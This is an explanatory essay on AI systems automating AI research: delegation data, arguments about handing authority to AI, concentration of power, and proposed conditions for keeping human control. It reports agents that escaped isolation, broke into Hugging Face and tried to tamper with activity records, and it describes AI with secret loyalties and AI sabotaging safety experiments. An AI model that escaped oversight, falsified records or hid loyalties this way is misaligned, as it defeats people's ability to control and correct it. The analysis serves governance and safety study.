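Someone who no longer types code can still decide what it should do, so the share of research that AI completes with only high-level human supervision is a better measure of delegation. That share rose at Anthropic from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to the figures from Chan and colleagues given earlier. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, dates the start of the rise to February, when the share was under 1%. On either account, the change took about half a year.

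OpenAI's researchers direct their agents more closely. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human effort in mid-August, up from less than one before June. But among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

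OpenAI adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a one-page plan can lead to a month of experiments.

Over the past year, Anthropic staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often. Claude may need less correction, since its success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. However, a Claude model judged those successes, and one of its criteria was that the user had not needed to correct anything, so the score would also have risen if staff had stopped looking closely. One employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

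People could still stop a project in the summer of 2026. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to take cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security.

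In August, OpenAI further restricted one of those models, GPT-6 Astra, because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, researchers used 59% less computing power for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class, but they increased their use of other models enough to replace about 85% of the loss. So OpenAI's staff had the power to stop, but they used it after the agents had broken out, and restricting one model mostly moved the work to others.

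### Who picks the next step

Choosing what to try next may be the part of research that people have most reason to keep. In the Anthropic test described earlier, which a Claude model judged, the best model beat the researcher's choice at 64% of the 129 moments when that choice was poor. At the 127 moments when the choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Each sample tilts the result, in opposite directions, so neither figure shows how often AI would choose better over a whole project. Suppose the best model's own figure for the strong moments was also 20%, and that a share *w* of a researcher's choices are weak. The model would then win

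0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

of the time, which is more than half only if *w* is above about 68%. Against a researcher who chooses badly a quarter of the time, it would win 31% of the time.

A laboratory that wanted the best decisions in spring 2026 would therefore have shown people the model's suggestion and let them decide. Ideally, the researcher would accept the 31% of suggestions that were better and ignore the rest. But she has to choose without knowing how the session will end, which the judge knew. If she can't tell which suggestions are better, she gains little from them, and as the models improve she will have more reason to accept every suggestion.

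### Why people become the slowest step

In the ten-day round of research described earlier, the single day of human decisions came to take up almost all the time. The rule behind this, Amdahl's law, is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI does 95% of the work in a laboratory and becomes 100 times faster at it, while people spend the same time as before reviewing the results. The laboratory becomes about 17 times faster.

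The same rule explains why the pressure to drop the review grows. At the start, skipping it would have made a laboratory about 5% faster. Once AI has sped up everything else, skipping it makes the laboratory more than six times faster. The review still takes as long as before and may catch just as many mistakes.

Anthropic has seen this outside engineering too, where its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. In engineering, it has delegated part of the review to an automated Claude reviewer, which reads proposed code changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website.

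That is a good reason to add an AI reviewer, but not to remove the human ones. The test covered only bugs that people had missed, so it can't show how many of the bugs people catch the AI would miss.

### Whether losing control is the plan

Kelsey Piper accuses the companies of intending to let this happen. She says OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do most of the work of developing better AI within about two years. She thinks people don't have enough attention to monitor all the AIs this would involve, and that the public would try to stop the companies if it knew.

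The companies accept much of her description but not her conclusion. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 and says it would work under human supervision. It also says that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, that it doesn't yet know how to achieve it safely, and that it will slow or stop work on systems it can't make safe enough. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

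Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds OpenAI's position circular. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but he thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences, largely against other AI.

Piper uses "plan" both for automating research and for losing control of it. The companies intend only the first, though they could foresee the second and go ahead anyway. She is right that people would examine a smaller share of the work. But they might still keep the few decisions that matter most, such as whether to put a successor to work, which could come up only four times a year. Whether that amounted to control would depend on how well they could judge each successor and whether anyone could realistically say no.

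### Losing influence without anyone taking it

People could also lose control gradually, outside the laboratories, even if every AI did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could do the same jobs better and more cheaply, these institutions would have less reason to do what people want.

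Changes in one institution can also speed up changes in another. A company that employs hardly anyone can use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it, and a government funded by taxes on such companies has less to fear from its voters. This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that kept its human managers on principle might lose its customers to a competitor that replaced them.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that in five, ten or twenty years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could still have their votes and property but little idea how to use them.

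Critics reply that people can keep power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, own property and strongly influence governments. People might also have their own AIs to read proposed laws, explain what is at stake and bargain for them. If those AIs followed instructions, it is hard to see who would decide to ignore everybody. Paul Christiano thought people would be more likely to prevent this loss of influence than the economic changes he predicted.

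The example of pensioners is weaker evidence than it seems, because other people enforce pensioners' rights. Police officers, judges and soldiers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI did those jobs, pensioners and everyone else would depend on whoever gave the AI its orders. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that people could make rules early, while governments and companies still need them, since the argument for gradual disempowerment is strongest if people wait.

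### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 people in the AI industry began to argue publicly about whether humanity should deliberately give up some decisions. In October Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" accepting a future in which machines replace people as the driving force of society. He said insiders accepted this future because they thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his listeners to reject the consensus.

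In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a laboratory employee who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he could not "see any other option for where humanity will go", and he thought it much better than everyone dying.

The companies' leaders joined the argument on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. People who hold this view often compare it to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars drive more safely than they do. Likewise, they argue, if AI can prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it do so might be irrational or even wrong.

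Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would really want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

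Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accused rivals of taking positions based on "vibes" while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

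Amodei's distinction works well for cars but less well for AI research. A passenger who lets the car drive still decides where to go, and millions of earlier journeys show how safe the car is. An AI that designs a successor is also completing a task from beginning to end, but the result will affect how AI carries out every later task, including any in governing. Amodei seems to recognize this, because he named AI that develops the next generation without adequate human supervision as a case where people may need to slow down or stop.

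Five days later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It treats human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, reports that the company would let these limits evolve and would measure progress by perplexity. Perplexity normally describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

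His verdict is harsh, because the proposal also asks developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. But capping how well one model predicts text would not limit how many copies a company runs or what tools it gives them, so a million copies of a permitted model might still make decisions faster than people could follow.

Outsiders doubted both sides. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports one. The estimate is Teslo's own impression, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote her essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that Amodei's denial matches his record, but thinks the deeper problem is that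 no company has a workable alternative. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligence.

Mowshowitz discusses one proposed alternative, from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who suggests using AI to monitor other AI so that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones and people stay in control. Barak thinks this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. So the leaders' public agreement that people should stay in charge is weak evidence of what any company would do if keeping people in charge made it six times slower than its rivals.

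### If only a few people give the orders

Even if people keep control and every successor does what its principals ask, those principals might be very few. In Tegmark's story, the Omegas keep control of their AI, Prometheus, from beginning to end and use it to take control of the rest of the world.

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A president who orders the army to arrest the legislature depends on thousands of soldiers and officials, and enough refusals can stop him. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could remove this protection by doing the soldiers' and officials' work. An AI that follows instructions is also the least likely to refuse. Its obedience would let people correct its mistakes, but it would also help a usurper unless the AI accepted orders only within limits that the usurper couldn't change.

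Chan and colleagues raise a more general concern. Companies, branches of government and states can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and outperform the rest, and during an intelligence explosion one of them might gain that ability. For example, a small group with secret access to the best AI could work out how to persuade each important decision-maker, or a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one.

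An order for an AI with secret loyalties would be especially dangerous. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and two co-authors, warns that someone could build such systems. A senior employee might ask the laboratory's AI for a successor that behaves normally in every test but serves the employee when it matters. Any successor is hard to judge because it could have a hidden aim, and in this case the aim would come from a person. If that successor built the next one, it could pass the loyalty on.

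The companies' usual answer is to spread AI widely. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) prefers a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a few companies hold it through superintelligence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July for giving everyone a "personal superintelligence", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

Widespread access to AI would make it harder for one group to surprise everybody else. It protects people less when they rent the AI from the company they need protection against. The company can keep a better model for itself, change the one its customers use, or cut them off. People who download a model and run it on their own computers don't have this problem, but nobody can take the model back from them if it turns out to be dangerous.

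### If many people give the orders

Widespread control brings a different danger. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, asked in the title of a 2024 essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* He reasons roughly as follows:

1. If people solve alignment, they will probably use the solution to build AI that follows its owners' orders.
2. Unless the first owners stop everyone else from building such AI, which could be risky or bloody, it will spread.
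3. Each owner could then order an AI to improve itself in secret and prepare an attack.
4. Whoever attacks first would probably win, so owners who hope for peace may lose to one who doesn't.

War could start even if none of the owners wanted it. Suppose each of two rivals values lasting peace at 10, winning by a surprise attack at 7 and suffering such an attack at 0. A rival who thinks the other has a probability *q* of attacking can expect 10(1 − *q*) from waiting. If *q* is above 30%, attacking looks better, even though both would prefer peace. An explosion that people controlled well could make war more likely, because an AI that reliably does what its owners want is a better weapon than one that might not. Chan and colleagues also warn that rivals might threaten or attack a country before its lead became decisive.

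Smaller groups also matter if they could afford to cause great destruction. In *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power that comes with a deep understanding of nature, which could lead to simple and inexpensive ways for a person or an AI to cause enormous harm. He worries that work on alignment brings this danger closer by making AI more useful to customers. MacAskill and Moorhouse list engineered pathogens and vast swarms of small drones among the weapons that rapid research could produce.

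An order for something harmless can also produce dangerous knowledge. To design a vaccine that keeps working as a virus changes, an AI may need to predict which changes would help the virus escape the immunity that a vaccine provides. Someone with the same predictions could try to make those changes.

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how many people can place a dangerous order. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophic attack within ten years, assuming each of these people independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of ordering one.

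| People or groups who could order an attack | Every attack succeeds | Defences stop 99 attacks in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

The probabilities are invented, and real rivals don't act independently, since each one's fear depends on what the others do. The first row also leaves out the main danger of having one group in charge, that it could rule everyone without attacking anyone. But the table shows why people who worry about weapons tend to want fewer groups controlling the most powerful AI, while people who worry about tyranny want more. It also shows how much good defences would help with both worries, by making it safer to share the technology.

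### What defence and the spread of AI could do

How well defence would work depends on the weapon. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both work mostly in software, so Chan and colleagues think the two could keep pace with each other. An AI that can find flaws for attackers can also help defenders find and fix them.

Biology is less favourable, because AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself. People have to manufacture the vaccine, deliver it and give it to one person at a time. If infections doubled every three days, a thousand cases would become a million in a month. Even if an AI designed the vaccine in an afternoon, making and delivering it might still take too long. Defences that work against many diseases, such as stocks of good masks and clean indoor air, could be in place before anyone knew what the next virus was.

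The other hope is that rivals would catch up with the leader soon enough that no lead became decisive. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by about four months. That gap is modest at today's pace of research, but if the leaders moved ten times faster and their rivals stayed four months behind, it would equal more than three years of today's progress. Four months might then be a long enough lead to win a war, though it isn't in 2026.

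Rivals might catch up faster if they could copy methods or buy access to the leading AI. Weapons also take time to build even after AI has designed them, and AI may surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it does so in everything, which would give other countries some warning. Chan and colleagues mention both points among the reasons that the worst outcomes are uncertain. Neither helps much against an attack carried out entirely by computer, such as one that disabled another country's data centres before that country could respond.

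People who controlled an intelligence explosion could choose which technologies came first. A laboratory could order better air filters, faster vaccine production and more secure software before it asked for anything that made pathogens easier to design. Chan and colleagues warn about the reverse sequence, in which AI that is good at biology arrives before the safeguards against its misuse. But one laboratory's caution would not protect people if another laboratory ordered the dangerous technology first.

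## Conditions under which people might stay in charge

A laboratory could do everything necessary to control its own AI and still lose out to a rival that did none of it. So a plan for control needs conditions within each laboratory and conditions between them. Scientists, companies and legislators have proposed six:

| Condition | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| People approve each successor | AI builds the next AI before anyone has agreed to it |
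| Limits on how fast capability may rise | New systems arrive faster than people can judge them |
| Safety requirements before each step | A laboratory puts an AI to work and looks for faults afterwards |
| Outside examiners and regular reports | Everyone who knows about a danger works for a company that profits from ignoring it |
| A tested ability to stop and go back | People find a fault but can no longer manage without the faulty AI |
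| Agreements between rivals | A laboratory that meets the other conditions falls behind one that skips them |

### Approving each successor

The best-known version of this condition comes from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories of the meeting's statement. Under that statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

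The rule requires people to assist as well as approve, so it would not be enough for them to sign off on a successor that AI had built alone. The rule also concerns what an AI is able to do. On a literal reading, an AI that could build its own successor unaided would break the rule even if it never tried. On a looser reading, a laboratory could have such an AI as long as it withheld the computing power and permissions the AI would need to build one.

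The statement did not explain what counts as approval. A year later, 20 experts spent two days working on this and related questions. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, report the results. They acknowledge that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, and instead describe what developers should have in place before AI reaches either of two thresholds:

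- **AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering.** A laboratory has reached this point if giving up its agents would cost more productivity than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their AI. They should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting a training run that nobody authorised.
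- **AI agents can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities.** This means that within about a year, with modest computing power and a handful of human helpers, they could become able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By then, developers should promptly tell their governments about new dangers, and their security should be good enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing their most important software.

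Anthropic had probably passed the first threshold by spring 2026. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but any figure above two would pass the threshold. Giving up AI would then cut output by more than half, while laying off half the staff would probably cut it by half at most.

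Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds communication tools that bind nobody, so passing one has no automatic consequences. They also warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started in April 2025, when they wrote, would not be ready before spring 2027.

For approval, their most useful recommendation is that developers should understand the safety evidence themselves and not let AI assess it unless they have a compelling reason to trust that AI. This amounts to giving staff design authority over the parts of a successor AI that make it safe and leaving the rest to AI, though staff would still have to know which parts those are.

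Together with what the nuclear industry expects of a design authority, this suggests a practical test. Approval is meaningful if:

1. the approvers have evidence that does not come from the AI that designed the successor;
2. they have time to examine it before the successor starts work;
3. they can refuse without losing their jobs, and a refusal changes what happens next;
4. they reject faulty successors that somebody has planted to test them.

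A laboratory can measure the last of these. It could plant a hidden fault in an old model and submit it for approval without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers caught ten out of ten planted faults, the laboratory could be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about one in four. Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in twenty would take about 60 catches in a row. With a new successor every three months, 60 real approvals would take 15 years, so nearly all the tests would have to be rehearsals. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about faults that nobody had thought to plant.

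Ginns and colleagues would require a person to sign off whenever a laboratory creates or promotes a successor AI. As of late 2026, companies still decide who signs off and what that person must know.

### Limiting how fast capability rises

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. People would then have smaller steps to judge and more time to do it. To enforce a limit, regulators would need a measure of capability that works on AI nobody has built yet.

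Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but software could drive an intelligence explosion without more of it. If training methods double in efficiency every 4.5 months, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can do about six times as much with them after a year. If efficiency doubled ten times as often, the laboratory could do about 100 million times as much.

Regulators could instead measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. Anthropic reports that this length has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. A limit set at the older rate would let task length grow about 3.3-fold a year instead of eightfold. However, METR, which runs the test, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest its tests could measure. To measure longer tasks,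 METR would need people to spend days or weeks on each new one.

Some companies track how much computing power they need to reach a fixed training loss, a score for how badly a model predicts its training data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes such measures as both valuable and relatively easy to collect. They would reveal better training methods but miss gains from better tools or from running more copies of a model.

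A limit would also have to cover the models a company uses internally, because those do the research. If it covered only products, a company could develop several generations of AI before releasing one. As of late 2026, this condition is still a proposal.

### Meeting safety requirements first

Companies can normally release a product unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. The scientists in Beijing instead wanted AI developers to have to show convincingly, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a red line. At their next meeting, in Venice, they said developers should show this to their own governments. Countries could enforce global standards by denying market access to those who don't comply, according to *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* in Noema.

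Pachocki similarly wants to turn AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published such a commitment, a policy on what safeguards they will have in place as their models become more capable.

A laboratory could not write a full safety case for each of the millions of tasks its agents carry out. Ginns and colleagues propose that people instead sort an AI's expected actions by risk before each research project. Routine work would go ahead at full speed, but people would have to approve a written case for anything harder to reverse, such as a change to how the laboratory trains the next model or to the tests that model must pass.

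It is hard to say how safe is safe enough. Before the first atomic test, scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend a standard close to Compton's for AI, and fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more. Over twenty successors, a risk of three in a million for each adds up to about six in 100,000, while a risk of 10% for each would leave a 12% chance of avoiding disaster.

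No laboratory could show through testing alone that it met Compton's standard, because that would take about a million trials without a failure, each as realistic as putting a new AI to work. Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave in new situations, as Pachocki admits. Until they do, safety requirements will probably have to specify what developers must do and what evidence they must produce, and any figure for the remaining risk will be largely guesswork.

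### Outside examiners and regular reports

Chan and colleagues propose that companies send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. These would cover three subjects:

- what might hold back an explosion, including how the company divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers;
- how much of the research AI does, and how quickly the models are improving;
- how the company decides to give AI more of the work, how it oversees that work, and what has gone wrong.

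Auditors could also test models before a company starts using them internally, or work inside the company, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already do at nuclear plants.

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and showed that outsiders can learn a lot this way. But Anthropic could and did redact METR's findings.

The law requires much less. Toner and colleagues report on a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They find that the main transparency rules for advanced AI, the European Union's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, do little to reveal how far companies have automated their research. The EU's AI Act may not apply to a model that a company uses only outside the EU.

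Employees could fill some of the gaps, but most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, so a researcher who reported something dangerous but legal might have no protection. SB 53 includes protections meant for employees of AI companies, and Toner and colleagues suggest more protections of that kind.

Compulsory reporting has drawbacks. Some workshop participants who had worked in government said that AI companies were willing to share information informally. If the law required disclosure, company lawyers might control what was shared, and the list of required information could soon be out of date. The data also might not settle the argument, because people with different views of how AI research works can interpret the same figures differently.

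Ginns and colleagues would add an independent review panel that could report to a government body without going through the company's board. This deals with the risk that, under internal oversight, the people who hear about a problem are also those who would lose most by stopping work.

### Stopping and going back

OpenAI's two-week pause in July 2026 showed that a company could stop some of its training, but restricting GPT-6 Astra in August mostly moved the work to other models. A test of whether a company can stop would therefore have to check that the research itself stops.

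Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, AI companies and data centre operators plan how to pause particular research jobs. They also recommend emergency plans for a loss of control, and war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Ginns and colleagues propose that the company could restart research after an emergency stop only if someone on the outside panel agreed. They tried their whole structure on five imagined incidents, based on things AI systems had done in experiments, and concluded that it would have stopped three before they took effect. Nobody has yet tried the structure in a working laboratory.

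Going back to an older model is harder than stopping, because a company can do it only if it can still work without the newer one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that whole economies could become so dependent on AI that switching it off would be ruinous. A laboratory could test its own dependence by using only its previous model for one day every three months. If the staff got little done that day, the laboratory would know it could not easily go back.

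The older model might also not be enough to undo the damage. Clymer and colleagues list ways in which a misaligned AI could sabotage a laboratory, including planting dangerous goals in training data and falsifying safety experiments. The staff would have to find and recheck everything the AI had worked on. If the AI had spent three months doing research at ten times today's pace, that might be 2.5 years' worth of research at today's pace. If somebody had stolen a copy of the AI, the laboratory could not remove it by changing its own systems.

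### Agreements between rivals

Anthropic has set out what a verifiable pause would need:

- several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, that agree to stop under the same conditions;
- a way for each to check that the others have stopped;
- agreed rules about what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

Checking compliance is the hardest part, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and the chips it uses have many other purposes. Anthropic points out that countries have verified arms treaties before, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but that the methods and the trust took decades to develop.

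Inspectors would not have to catch every cheat. Suppose a laboratory gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if caught, and that inspectors catch it with probability *p*. Cheating pays if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*

If the penalty for cheating is as large as the gain, a cheat will lose more than it gains on average once inspectors catch more than 50% of cheats. If the penalty is only a quarter of the gain, they need to catch more than 80%. They also need to catch cheats quickly, because even three months of hidden research during an explosion might leave a laboratory too powerful to punish.

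Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses would work. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect states to restrain each other mainly by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. Such threats might slow a race, but they could also start a conflict, and they give lagging states a reason to call almost any leading project threatening.

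They worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a population of AI systems does AI research with full autonomy. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They think people would be highly likely to lose control of such a process if they started it at full speed, even with the best current safeguards. They also reject the idea that researchers could solve the problem once and for all beforehand, because they see controlling a recursion as similar to keeping a large institution from drifting away from its mission, which takes constant adjustment.

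Pachocki wants companies to slow down voluntarily before there is a treaty, until shared safety requirements are in place. In September he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. Many people in the industry apparently agree. Clark reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

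Governments have not agreed to anything like this. Even the scientists who proposed the red line in 2024 have turned to more immediate dangers. Their latest statement focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse, and mentions loss of control as one of the challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Some American legislators would go further than a pause. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. Also in November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive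 self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, but neither ban is law.

The effect of a ban on self-improvement would depend on how it defined the term. If it covered only AI that builds a successor with no human involvement, a company could comply by having someone click "approve". But every leading laboratory would already be breaking a ban on any AI that helps to build better AI. Legislators would therefore need a test of meaningful approval, which the 2024 red line lacks.

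### What 25 researchers thought

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked AI researchers about these remedies. They invited 182 and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, three worked elsewhere in industry, nine were at universities and two were at nonprofits.

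Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would make other risks from AI worse. In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Six people worried that power would become concentrated. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although many doubted that progress would be explosive. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

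They were divided over red lines. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A rule against passing a particular benchmark is easy to enforce but may have little to do with an explosion, while a rule against "autonomous self-improvement" addresses the danger more directly but is hard to apply because such improvement is hard to measure. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Others thought that a limit could be set too early, blocking useful work, or too late to be of any use.

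Almost all of them favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without being asked. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, the public will not learn much about them from the products it can buy.

The interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are. Field and colleagues did not choose a random sample, 86% of those invited did not take part, and people who take an intelligence explosion seriously may have been more willing to talk about one. The interviews also took place before the acceleration of 2026, which may have changed some people's minds about waiting for more evidence.

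### What the conditions would cost

The usual objection is that cautious laboratories would fall behind reckless ones. This is a strong argument against relying on one company's restraint, but a weaker one against rules that cover every leading laboratory in a country, and weaker still against a verifiable international agreement. However, of the six conditions, such an agreement is the furthest from being met, and the other five may not last without it.

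Another objection is that governments could abuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research everywhere except at a favoured company. Some of the interviewed researchers thought enforcing red lines would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. A government that could pause any data centre could also use that power against its critics. Published criteria, courts that can overturn a decision and examiners from more than one country would reduce this danger, but they would take time that people might not have in an emergency.

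Delay can also lead to deaths. If AI would take two months to design a new drug during an explosion, slowing the research tenfold would stretch that to 20 months. With five years of trials either way, patients would get the drug after 80 months instead of 62. About 60 million people die each year, so 90 million would die during that 18-month delay, or about 1% of everyone alive. Even if AI could otherwise have prevented all those deaths, which is far more than anyone should expect, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about one percentage point. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled explosion has a 10% chance of killing everyone should therefore accept long delays if they would remove much of the risk, but someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 should not.

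### Whether it would still be an explosion

An intelligence explosion is fast by definition, so people could slow one down until it no longer counted as one. How fast it could go under human control depends on how often people approve a successor and how large a step they can judge. The table measures progress by how many years it would take at today's pace.

| Successors approved each year | Progress in each step | Total progress in a year |
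|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months | 1 year |
| 4 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 4 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 12 | 6 months | 6 years |

Four years of progress in one year is the same rate as two years in six months, which just about qualifies as an explosion. To control it, every three months people would have to judge an AI that was a year of progress ahead of the last one, or judge smaller steps more often. Nobody knows whether they could. If they could manage only six months' progress every three months, progress would be fast but not an explosion.

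Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, thinks people can govern AI self-improvement only while delays keep it slow enough for human institutions, and he warns that those delays are eroding. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. Nearly all of these neutrons appear at once, and fewer than 1% arrive seconds or more later. Engineers run reactors so that the chain reaction depends on the late ones, which keeps power changes slow enough to control.

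The comparison also suggests that people could get much of what they wanted from an intelligence explosion without having one. A large power reactor releases about as much heat in a day as four Hiroshima bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues end with a similar hope that rivals, once they trusted each other more, could jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. People would wait longer for the batteries and vaccines but have more time to decide which AI should design them.
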